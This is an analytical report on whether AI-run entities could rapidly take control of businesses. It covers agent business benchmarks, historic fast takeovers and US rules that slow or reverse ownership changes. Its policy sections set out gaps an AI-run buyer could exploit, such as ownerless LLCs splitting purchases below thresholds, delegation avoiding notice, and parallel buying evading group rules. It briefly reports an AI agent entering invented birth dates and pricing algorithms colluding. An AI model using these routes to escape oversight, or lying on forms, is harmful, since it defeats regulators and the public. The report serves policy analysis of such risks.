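The test most like the opening weeks of the flash economy ended in December 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting, and that its AI could create more agents to help. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money.

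| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 sold products that people wanted, mainly same-day funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits, but spent too much on advertising. Its five businesses together spent about $1,711, or $2.45 for every dollar of revenue. These figures leave out the cost of running the models.

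The gap was smaller than it looks from the losses. Every sale came through Google ads, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by humans. At 4 per cent, the same spending would have brought in about $1,642, and Fable's businesses would have lost only about $14 each, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Three days is also very little time for a new business to find customers, and many businesses started by people would lose money in that time.

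The test's rules barred agents from contacting strangers who had not approached them first, so they could not work as Critch's DAOs do, by finding partners through email and taking a cut of each deal. A broker needs little advertising and no stock, so it might become profitable sooner than a printer of funeral programmes, but the test neither supports nor rules this out.

Signing up for ordinary services was surprisingly hard for the AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon completed more of these tasks alone, but twice entered an invented date of birth. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one because it would have been false. An AI agent therefore still needs a person wherever a form requires one, unless it lies and exposes the business's owners to legal risk.

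Existing companies face a different question: whether AI can do the work they already pay people to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A company may still delegate to an AI below that standard if the AI is much faster or cheaper and someone corrects its mistakes. That person would then keep part of the real authority.

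### Bargaining and trading

By April 2026, Anthropic had also tested whether AI agents could bargain on people's behalf. In *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings in a marketplace on Slack, the company's messaging system. The agents could offer items for sale, bid on other people's items and close deals, and they did not consult the employees once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times, and employees exchanged goods based on the results of one run. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5.

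The design shows how easily people will give up the final say when little is at stake. Colleagues trading household goods have good reasons to be honest, and can go back to each other if something goes wrong. The DAOs in the flash economy negotiate with companies that have lawyers, competing offers and no reason to trust them. Andon Labs' simulation comes somewhat closer to those conditions by including hostile suppliers. In another version, several AI agents operate vending machines at the same location. They may trade or collaborate, though each agent's score depends only on its own money, and they have started price wars.

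There is less evidence about trading. In October 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model about 5 per cent. The other four, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, lost between roughly 30 and 63 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the losses are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

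The winner's gain is also weak evidence of skill. If a price typically moves by 3 per cent a day, a position worth three times the trader's own money typically gains or loses about 37 per cent of that money over 17 days (3 × 3% × √17). A trader choosing at random could easily have made 22 per cent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the DAOs can predict the stock market by day 90. Showing that an AI had this ability would take hundreds of separate forecasts, recorded before the prices moved.

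An AI that takes over managing an established company needs fewer of these abilities than a DAO does. The company already has customers, suppliers, a credit record and staff who can sign forms, none of which the 15 new businesses had. Its directors can also hand over one department at a time and keep control of the work the AI does badly. Delegation could therefore put a large part of the economy under AI management before any AI system could build a profitable company from nothing.

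## Past cases in which ownership moved and production did not

Four cases between 1995 and 2022 show how fast ownership and control of a business can change, what happens to its output, and whether the change lasts. None of them involved AI-run entities.

### Beanstalk: a majority for a single transaction

Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a stablecoin called Bean. Its developers, Beanstalk Farms (2022), reported that eight months after launch, the coins in circulation were worth $100 million and users had put $144 million into its pools. New voting tokens could be used to vote immediately. Under an emergency rule, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal immediately if it had been submitted at least 24 hours earlier.

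The attacker paid for votes with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. Unlike most blockchain loans, a flash loan needs no security. If the borrower has not repaid by the end of the transaction, the blockchain cancels every step in it, including the loan. The attack, on 17 April 2022, went as follows:

1. At least a day beforehand, the attacker submitted proposals for a vote. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that the attacker disguised the harmful instructions as a donation to Ukraine.
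2. After the 24 hours had passed, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in digital tokens.
3. The attacker used the borrowed tokens to obtain voting power. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the attacker's share of the votes at 80 per cent.
4. The attacker approved the proposal under the emergency rule, and Beanstalk's program carried it out at once.
5. Beanstalk's assets went to the attacker, who repaid the loan and kept what was left.

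The attack on Beanstalk, from the loan to its repayment, happened in one transaction. Morris (2022) reports in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that it took 13 seconds. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) estimate the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Much of the difference was presumably in Beanstalk's own tokens. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2022) reports that the Bean token fell from $1 to 10 cents the same day.

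The attacker kept the money but lost control of the DAO. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) describes how the developers switched off voting, paused the program and destroyed the Beans still in the attacker's contract. In August, holders of more than 99 per cent of the voting tokens backed a relaunch, according to The Block's *Beanstalk stablecoin relaunches four months after $182 million exploit*. The developers gave control of changes to a wallet that needs several people's signatures. The case fits the Law Commission's finding that founding developers often keep a good deal of control over DAOs.

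Beanstalk had no factories or goods, so the case shows how fast control can move but not what happens to production. Its property was all tokens, which a program could transfer. If it had owned a warehouse, the vote could have authorised a transfer, but a land registrar would still have had to record it. A flash loan is useless for buying ordinary American shares, because the borrower must repay before the transaction ends and the shares take a day to settle. Many DAOs now defeat flash-loan attacks by leaving a gap between a proposal and the vote on it.

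An attacker can still buy votes and hold them, but then other voters have time to react. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying tokens in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned DAO, and proposed to take over its treasury. The proposal narrowly failed after one of the founders appealed for votes against it. Six days later a second attacker bought more tokens than the opponents could outvote. But the remaining members had already proposed to lock everyone out of the treasury permanently, and their proposal would have taken effect first. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the second attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

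### Knight Capital: most of a company in five days

Faulty software ran out of control at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 and cost the firm's shareholders most of their company. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, Knight's staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded.

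While trying to fill 212 customer orders, that server made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its final loss was more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The New York Stock Exchange could have spared Knight by cancelling the trades. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Knight asked for more cancellations, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), but the SEC kept to the stricter cancellation rules it had adopted after exchanges cancelled thousands of trades in the "flash crash" of 2010.

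Knight needed new money before its customers and lenders left. On Sunday 5 August it turned down a $500 million loan from Citadel, a competitor. By the time the markets opened on Monday, a group including Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading firm GETCO had bought $400 million of new preferred shares. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012), the investors could convert these into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73 per cent of the company. The existing shareholders, who had owned all of it on Friday, would keep about 27 per cent.

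A deal of this size would normally have required shareholders' approval. Knight Capital Group (2012) said in a public notice that its audit committee thought waiting for a vote might destroy the firm, so Knight used a stock exchange exception for companies in danger of failing. Even under the exception, shareholders were entitled to ten days' notice before the new shares could be converted or carry full voting rights. The investors would not accept the delay, so the exchange agreed to change its rule to shorten the notice period.

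The investors gained a claim on Knight's profits sooner than they gained control of the company. Four-fifths of the new shares had no votes at first, and the investors could exchange these for voting shares only after getting any required regulatory approvals. Knight had a month to appoint three new directors, two chosen by investors and one whom Jefferies had to approve.

Knight produced a service, and its output did fall for a while. The TRADE's *Knight Capital's algo trading unit rebounds after loss* (2012) reports that the volume handled by one division fell 48 per cent in August and rose 82 per cent in September, to about 5 per cent below July's level. Daily volume on Knight's currency trading platform fell from about $26 billion to $21 billion, then recovered to $25.8 billion, according to Euromoney's *Hotspot FX September volumes realign with market after dismal August*. Customers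 left because of the software failure, and the change of ownership probably helped bring them back.

The transfer stood, and in July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO. An AI-run fund with $400 million in cash might be able to rescue a company over a weekend on similar terms, if the company's board and regulators accepted the fund as an owner.

### Porsche and Volkswagen: shares nobody could buy

In 2005 Porsche, then an independent sports-car maker, set out to take over Volkswagen, one of the world's largest carmakers. Allen, Haas and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the attempt in *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage*, using documents from a criminal case in Stuttgart. In July 2005, a committee of the families who controlled Porsche secretly approved a plan to acquire 80 per cent of Volkswagen's voting shares. The German state of Lower Saxony held the other 20 per cent or so.

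Porsche bought some shares directly and used cash-settled call options to prepare for buying others. Such an option pays its holder the amount by which the share price exceeds a fixed price. If the fixed price is €100 and the share rises to €300, the bank that sold the option pays Porsche €200, and Porsche can buy the share by adding €100 of its own. The option protects Porsche against a rising price but gives it no vote.

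Maple Bank, the bank in this case, would have lost heavily if Volkswagen's share price had risen. To protect itself, it bought a matching number of shares, then exchanged them with other banks for options and futures. Each bank kept its holding small enough to avoid disclosure. Many investors believed that German rules did not require Porsche to disclose cash-settled options either. Banks were holding a large block of Volkswagen's shares because of Porsche's options, and no public record showed the connection.

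By 4 March 2008, Porsche held shares and options that together covered more than 61 per cent of Volkswagen. Six days later it denied press reports that it intended to reach 75 per cent. On Sunday 26 October, it announced that it owned 42.6 per cent in shares, held options on another 31.5 per cent, and was aiming for 75 per cent. Lower Saxony held 20.3 per cent, which left at most 5.6 per cent for everyone else to trade.

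Short sellers had borrowed and sold about 13 per cent of Volkswagen's shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, but less than half that number was now available. The price rose from about €210 on Friday to more than €1,005 on Tuesday, which briefly made Volkswagen the most valuable listed company in the world. Allen and colleagues estimate that the short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche gained at least €6 billion. By the end of December the price had fallen to €250.

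Porsche had sold put options, which obliged it to pay out if Volkswagen's share price fell. In the week before the announcement, its options lost nearly €16 billion in value, almost as much as its book equity. Allen and colleagues conclude that Porsche manipulated the market to save itself from insolvency. Prosecutors charged two Porsche executives with market manipulation, but neither was convicted on that charge.

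Porsche gained a majority of Volkswagen's voting shares on 5 January 2009, when its holding reached 50.76 per cent. It had also wanted a domination agreement, a contract that would have given it control of Volkswagen. The agreement required 75 per cent of the votes at a shareholder meeting, and a special law on Volkswagen let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with its fifth of the shares.

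Porsche, meanwhile, was short of cash. It barely managed to refinance a €10 billion loan in March 2009, and in June KfW, Germany's state development bank, refused to lend it €1.75 billion. Volkswagen bought 49.9 per cent of Porsche's car-making business that December and the rest in 2012. Porsche's holding company kept its majority of Volkswagen's voting shares, so the families ended up with a controlling stake in Volkswagen.

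Volkswagen's output hardly changed during this time. It sold a little over six million vehicles in each of 2007, 2008 and 2009. Porsche made far more of its profit from options than from cars. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* reports that options brought in €6.83 billion of its €8.6 billion profit in the financial year before the announcement.

The Porsche case is better evidence that a buyer can hide a growing stake than that it can build one quickly. Investors learned in a day that almost no shares were left to buy, but Porsche had taken three years to reach that position. An AI-run fund that copied the method would need a bank willing to sell it options on a huge scale, and enough credit to get through a week of heavy losses.

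### Loans for shares: oil companies as security

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and parliament had banned it from selling its stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that it borrow against them instead. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes how businessmen lent the government about $800 million in total and received shares in 12 large companies to manage in trust. If the government did not repay them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

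Both sets of auctions appeared corrupt. The winners were often front companies for the auctioneers, and their bids were barely above the starting price. Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, held its auction in a remote Siberian town on a day when the local airport was closed, and its own pension fund won.

| Company | Shares pledged | Loan | Winner | Discount to October 1995 market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
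| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $170 million | Outside businessmen | 13% |
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | $159 million | Outside businessmen | 45% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | $100 million | Outside businessmen | 16% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | $88 million | Existing managers | 69% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | $35 million | Existing managers | 89% |

The largest discounts in the scheme went to Soviet-era managers who already ran their companies, although it is famous for enriching a handful of bankers, the "oligarchs". In those companies, the auctions strengthened the managers' control. The pledged shares were together worth between 8 and 10 per cent of a very small stock market.

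Prices were also low because the sales might be reversed. Many people expected the Communist candidate to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel them. The investor George Soros advised Boris Berezovsky, one of the bidders for Sibneft, to stay out because the shares were worth nothing, according to an associate of Berezovsky. After President Yeltsin won, the government could have repaid the loans and sold some of the shares for more. Treisman guesses that officials were too preoccupied with Yeltsin's heart surgery to begin another fight with the lenders.

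Legal ownership moved in about a year, but the new owners took longer to gain practical control. They had to remove managers with friends in the local police and drive out criminal gangs. In 1995, for example, the main production unit of Yukos was selling its oil through Chechen gangsters. The new owners also spent about three years pushing out minority shareholders, sometimes by issuing new shares to dilute their stakes.

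Russia's oil output stayed at around six million barrels a day from 1995 to 1999, then grew quickly. Treisman compares oil companies by who controlled them.

| Control of the oil company | Growth in output, 1999–2003 |
|---|---|
| Sold to outside businessmen (Yukos, Sibneft, Sidanko) | 62% |
| Sold to existing managers (LUKoil, Surgutneftegaz) | 46% |
| Still state-owned (Rosneft, Tatneft, Bashneft) | 15% |

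Treisman argues that the outsiders ran their companies better, partly by bringing in foreign managers and oil service firms. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, attributes a 50 per cent rise in the country's oil output to the scheme. This overstates the scheme's effect, since companies that kept their old managers grew by 46 per cent over nearly the same period. Oil prices also recovered, and some companies may have had better fields.

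Investment, like output, fell at first and later rose. Yukos and Sibneft together spent $661 million on exploration and production in 1998, $165 million in 1999, after a financial crisis, and nearly $1.6 billion in the first ten months of 2003. The change of owners may well have altered production, but only after several years.

Most of the sales survived, but that of Yukos, the largest success, did not. The stock market valued the company at $646 million in 1996 and $32.8 billion at the end of 2003. By 2005 Vladimir Putin's government had broken it up through tax claims, and the state-owned Rosneft later took over much of it. Public opinion offered Yukos's owners little protection. In a survey Treisman cites, only 18.5 per cent of Russians wanted privatised companies left with their current owners unchanged.

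### How the four transfers compare

| Case | What changed hands | Time taken | Money involved | Output | Did the transfer last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk | A majority of votes, then the treasury | Seconds, after a 24-hour wait | $1 billion borrowed, about $76 million kept | Nothing physical; service stopped for almost four months | The attacker lost control but kept the money |
| Knight Capital | Shares convertible into 73% of the company | Five days; full voting rights later | $400 million | Fell for a month, then mostly recovered | Yes, until a merger in 2013 |
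| Porsche and Volkswagen | 50.76% of voting shares | Three and a half years, partly hidden | Options worth up to €20.5 billion in October 2008 | Steady at about six million vehicles a year | The majority stake did; the full takeover failed |
| Loans for shares | Stakes of 5% to 51% in 12 companies | About a year, then three more to consolidate control | About $800 million | Flat until 1999, then rapid growth in oil | Mostly, but the state broke up Yukos |

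Control can therefore move within seconds to months while plants carry on as before, which supports part of the weak thesis. The cases are a poor guide to how often this could happen, because each depended on an unusual opportunity: a flaw in vote counting, a firm days from collapse, a gap in disclosure rules, or a government desperate for cash. To gain control of a large part of an economy within a year or two, AI-run entities would need to find many such opportunities at once.

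No past case comes close to that scale. Three of the transfers had one target each. The Russian scheme involved 12 companies, but Russia's whole stock market was then worth about $19 billion, roughly a seventh of the current value of Prologis, the American warehouse company.

People also planned or approved every one of these transfers, apart from Knight's accidental trades. Most of those people were identifiable, and courts could reach them and their property. Whether the share transfers lasted depended heavily on public authorities. American regulators refused to cancel Knight's trades, and the stock exchange waived the shareholder vote. Lower Saxony kept its veto over Volkswagen. The Russian government first let the oil sales stand and later destroyed Yukos. At Beanstalk, the developers restored control themselves because they could still pause the program.

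## Rules that delay or undo a change of ownership

A fund trying to take over large American companies would face rules that reveal who is buying, make the buyer wait, dilute the buyer's stake or reverse the purchase. Most of these rules apply when somebody buys shares, so they work less well against an AI that gains control in other ways.

### Disclosure and identity checks

Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of the voting shares of a listed US company must file a public notice, usually a Schedule 13D. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadline from ten days to five business days, and gave buyers two business days to report any later material change. The fund in the earlier example, which bought 0.1 per cent of a company each day, would pass 5 per cent after about ten weeks and own about 5.5 per cent when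 the notice was due. A fund that could buy large blocks from other investors might own far more by then.

The rule covers power over shares as well as legal title. According to *Schedules 13D and 13G*, an official guide for investors, a beneficial owner is anyone who directly or indirectly shares the power to vote or sell a share. It is less clear whether the rule covers holders of cash-settled options, which Porsche used to prepare its purchase of Volkswagen. In 2022 the SEC proposed treating certain holders of such contracts as owners of the underlying shares, but it then dropped the proposal and issued guidance on when the existing rules might already cover them.

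The US has largely abandoned its register of who owns private companies. From 2024, about 32 million companies were supposed to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. An August 2026 rule permanently exempted every company formed in the US (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). About 20,000 foreign companies still have to report, but they need not name their American owners. Officials will delete the information Americans have already provided (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*).

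Banks must still ask about a company's owners when it opens an account, although Bisanz and colleagues note that the Treasury has to revise this rule too. Banks generally ask for the name of every individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, and of one individual with significant responsibility for running it. An LLC with no members could list no owners, but it would still have to name a person who runs it, and that person might be only a stand-in.

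### Waiting periods

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the parties to a large takeover must notify the US competition authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, a purchase that leaves the buyer with holdings of $133.9 million or less never needs a notice, and one above $535.5 million always does unless an exemption applies. Between those figures, whether a notice is needed also depends on the size of the buyer and the seller.

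The authorities can demand more information, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the parties supply it, but they seldom do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites a court's finding that 92 per cent of notified deals lead to no investigation or further request.

If the authorities do nothing, the parties can complete the deal when the HSR waiting period ends. Ten takeovers notified on the same day could all go ahead a month later, and if thousands of notices arrived at once, officials might be unable to examine most of them. Buying an American insurer, by contrast, generally requires a state regulator's consent, so a backlog there would delay the buyer. The HSR rules exempt most purchases of homes, offices and rental property, and often purchases of companies that own little else. The DAO that buys real estate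 companies in Critch's story might therefore not have to give notice.

Foreign buyers may also need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that looks for national security risks. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) reports that CFIUS reviews took 45.4 days on average in 2025, and that cases ending in a fuller investigation took 82.8 days. These averages leave out more than 120 days when lapses in government funding paused CFIUS deadlines. CFIUS would normally have no role if an American formed an LLC in Delaware and let an AI run it.

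A new owner of shares may have to wait to vote them. The Delaware Code's *Fixing date for determination of stockholders of record* (2023) lets a board set the record date, which determines who may vote, between 10 and 60 days before a shareholder meeting. Some companies have staggered boards, on which only a third of the seats come up for election each year. A majority owner may then need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

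Delaware also limits what a hostile buyer can do with a company. The Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* generally bars a company from merging with a shareholder for three years after that shareholder acquires 15 per cent of the votes. The limit does not apply if the board approved the purchase in advance, or if the buyer reached at least 85 per cent in the same transaction that took it past 15 per cent. During the three years, the buyer can vote and elect a new board, but cannot easily merge the company into its own business and use the company's cash to repay the loans that financed the purchase. Maryland, where most large REITs are formed, has a similar rule that lasts five years, although boards can opt out.

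A DAO can write a waiting period into its program. Compound, a lending DAO, has typically allowed about two days before a vote opens, three days for voting and two more before the program carries out the result. In July 2024 a group that had gathered Compound tokens narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of the DAO's tokens into the group's own investment scheme. The final delay gave opponents time to negotiate, and the group cancelled the transfer. Beanstalk's emergency rule had no delay after the vote. A delay gives everyone else time to withdraw their money, though it cannot stop a buyer who keeps a majority.

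### Poison pills

A poison pill is a plan that lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares cheaply once the buyer's stake reaches a set level. The board can usually adopt one in a day, without a shareholder vote.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and an AI-run fund buys 15 million of them, enough to trigger the pill. The other shareholders can then buy one new share at $25 for each share they own. If they all do, the company issues 85 million shares and receives $2.125 billion. The fund's stake falls from 15 per cent to 8.1 per cent (15 million out of 185 million). The company is then worth $7.125 billion, or about $38.50 a share, so the fund has lost about $172 million and the other shareholders have gained that amount.

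Buyers almost never let a poison pill dilute their stake. In 2008, however, the software company Selectica used one to cut a competitor's stake from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent, and the Delaware courts upheld it. More often a pill forces the buyer to negotiate. Twitter's board adopted one the day after Elon Musk offered to buy the company in April 2022, and agreed to sell ten days later. A buyer can also stay below the trigger and persuade other shareholders to elect directors who will cancel the pill.

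Poison pills protect whoever already controls the board. If an AI-run fund gained control of a company while humans still held many of its shares, the company's directors could adopt a pill against any human investor trying to buy it back. Waiting periods would also slow that investor.

### Reversing a transfer

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. These trades had been made at least 60 per cent away from the price at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the fall. Some traders had bought shares at the lowest prices and resold them at prices within the limit. The exchanges cancelled their purchases but not their sales, so they owed shares they no longer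 had.

The exchanges chose the 60 per cent limit after the event. Rules adopted later that year set the limits in advance, at 30 per cent when a disruption affects more than 20 stocks, which is why most of Knight Capital's accidental trades in 2012 stood. Under these rules, cancellation depends only on price, so an exchange would have no reason to cancel an AI-run fund's purchases of a company's shares at ordinary prices.

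Insolvency law can undo older transfers. A US bankruptcy trustee can recover property that a company gave away, or sold for much less than it was worth, in the two years before bankruptcy if the company was insolvent at the time. State laws often allow four years. But someone who pays a fair price can normally keep what they bought, and an exemption protects most trades made through brokers and clearing houses. The power to recover property would mainly help creditors of an AI-run company that had moved its assets to sister companies.

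A freeze works faster because it leaves ownership unchanged and only stops the owner from using the property. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Foreign-investment rules can force a sale long after a deal closes. Morgan Lewis reports that a 2025 order required the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American business it had bought in 2020.

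Governments can also take a company outright. Britain announced on Sunday 17 February 2008 that it would nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. Parliament passed the law that Thursday, and the government owned the shares on Friday. An independent valuer later decided that the former shareholders were owed nothing, because the bank would have collapsed without public support. A profitable company would be more expensive to take. The US constitution requires fair compensation, so if the government nationalised an AI-run fund's companies, the fund might receive enough money to buy others.

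### How the rules would work against AI-run buyers

| Rule | Control gained by contract, loan or delegation | Many small buyers | Assets on a blockchain or owners abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure at 5 per cent | Applies only to power to vote or sell shares | Avoidable unless the buyers count as a group | Applies to shares in listed US companies, wherever the buyer is |
| Merger notice | Mostly does not apply | Avoidable unless the buyers have a common parent or a hidden arrangement | Depends mainly on the target's business in the US |
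| Poison pill | Does not apply | Avoidable in much the same way | Works on the company's own shares |
| Asset freeze | Works if the government names the entity | Slower, because officials must find each one | Works on major stablecoins, but not on tokens without a central issuer |
| Nationalisation | Works on the company, whoever runs it | Works, however many owners there are | Works only on property within reach of the state |

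In December 2025 the AI chipmaker Nvidia got much of what it would have gained by taking over Groq, a smaller chip designer, without buying the company. It licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and core engineers. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The companies did not have to notify the authorities, because a non-exclusive licence does not count as an asset at any price and hiring people does not require notice.

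The HSR rules let the authorities disregard any device used to avoid giving notice. HSF Kramer argues that the Groq deal was not such a device, because Groq remained in business, could license its technology to others, and had no arrangement for Nvidia to acquire it later. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the competition authorities, have described a stricter test, based on whether the benefit behind a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the notice. According to Reuters, the Justice Department is investigating the Groq deal. The authorities can challenge a completed deal even if it needed no notice, though the Congressional Research Service says such challenges are rare.

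Delegation usually avoids these rules. When a board hands management to an AI system, nobody acquires shares or assets, so nobody has to file a notice and the change does not trigger a poison pill. Making a loan does not require a merger notice either, and the HSR rules generally exempt a genuine lender that takes over a company after a default. The 5 per cent rule, however, also covers shared voting power. A firm whose AI votes its clients' shares at its own discretion therefore has to count all of those shares, but an adviser whose clients keep the final say probably does not.

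American sanctions have a similar weakness. They automatically cover companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties, but not companies those parties only control. If the US froze the assets of an AI-run entity, a company it managed but did not own would be unaffected until officials sanctioned that company too.

### Many buyers acting alike

Eleven funds that each held 4.9 per cent of a company would together hold 53.9 per cent, and none would have to file a Schedule 13D unless they were acting as a group. Courts can infer a group from circumstances, but buying the same shares at the same time is usually not enough.

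The merger rules add together purchases by companies with the same parent, and a company that nobody controls counts as its own parent. This would give an entity without owners a particular advantage. HSF Kramer explains that if such a company is newly formed and has no balance sheet, it is too small for the rules to apply to a purchase worth up to $535.5 million. The firm's example has two main owners with 49 per cent each, but an LLC with no members would apparently qualify too. Ninety-four such companies could together buy a $50 billion stake without any of them giving notice.

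Authorities have punished humans for similar schemes. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought shares in an American firm, Koppers, stopping just below the $15 million threshold then in force. It bought more through a partnership with two financial institutions, in which no partner held half. Beazer later acquired all the shares, and paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in 2019 for using a shell company to complete a $6.1 billion sale before clearance. Both buyers kept what they had bought, and the penalties were tiny compared with the purchase prices.

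Those cases depended on arrangements to pass shares to the real buyer later. Copies of one AI model might buy the same shares without any arrangement, because they analysed the same information in the same way. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cites evidence from German petrol stations that this may already be happening. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns prices rather than takeovers, but it suggests that a rule that depends on finding an agreement could miss coordinated behaviour among AI systems.

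Boards would also have trouble designing a pill for this problem. In 2021 a Delaware court struck down a pill at Williams, a pipeline company, because it restricted ordinary shareholders too much. The pill was triggered when a buyer reached 5 per cent of the shares, and it could treat shareholders as one buyer merely for acting in parallel.

Identity checks become harder to pass as the number of buyers grows. Ninety-four companies would need 94 accounts, each with a named person. If the same person appeared on all of them, a bank might well notice. If the companies used 94 different people, any of them could go to the police.

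### Blockchains, permissive countries and territory

Some assets have no registrar or bank that a government can order to stop a transfer. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where digital tokens came from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the contracts nobody could change were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, though it could still punish people for using such programs.

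This matters less for an AI-run entity that wants to control factories, because a factory stays in some state's territory. The local government controls the land register, the courts and the police, and can act against the factory even if its owner is a DAO registered in the Marshall Islands.

Germany did something similar in 2022. At the end of March, the Russian gas company Gazprom gave up its German subsidiary, which ran the country's largest gas storage site. An obscure Russian company called Palmary became involved in the subsidiary's ownership, and the new owners ordered its liquidation. On 4 April, the German government gave the shareholders' voting rights to its energy regulator, citing unclear ownership and a failure to obtain approval. It nationalised the subsidiary in November. Officials could take control without finding out who was behind Palmary, because the subsidiary and its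 gas stores were in Germany.

Germany was dealing with one well-known company in an industry it already regulated, whereas a government facing thousands of quiet purchases would first have to notice them. Reversing a purchase can also be expensive, because many treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from a state that takes their property. In 2014 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to the former majority owners of Yukos, an oil company Russia had broken up, but Russia refused to pay and kept the oilfields.

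### Proposals aimed at AI

A register linking AI agents to the people responsible for them, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, would help most against many small buyers. Officials could see that 94 companies relied on the same operator or model. But the 5 per cent rule and the merger thresholds would also have to combine the holdings of companies with a common operator, even if the companies had no common owner or agreement. The Housing Acquisitions Review and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would take a small step in this direction by treating all the homes that one person buys in a year as a single purchase for the merger thresholds, but it would not combine purchases by separate entities.

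Someone also has to enforce registration. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that no central authority oversees agents on the open internet, and that standards for identifying agents are still missing. An unregistered agent could keep trading digital tokens. To buy ordinary shares or land, it would need a broker or a land registrar, and the law could forbid them to serve it.

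Requiring every company to have a human owner would close the gap that ownerless entities create. Delaware's proposed AI company comes close by requiring an owner, though not necessarily a human one. But a human-owner rule would not affect an AI that managed a company for an owner who never intervened. The rule would also be hard to enforce in the US now that the Treasury no longer collects the names of most companies' owners.

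*Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020), an article by a law professor, suggests requiring smart contracts in financial assets to include a circuit breaker that can stop them. It would also require the underlying blockchain to have identifiable operators who can undo mistaken transactions. The article is about financial crises, but these measures would also make it easier to reverse a takeover like Beanstalk's. They would not work for tokens on a public blockchain whose operators ignored the rule. The article also proposes that officials approve financial algorithms before anyone uses them. This would delay delegation to AI traders, which current rules mostly don't do.

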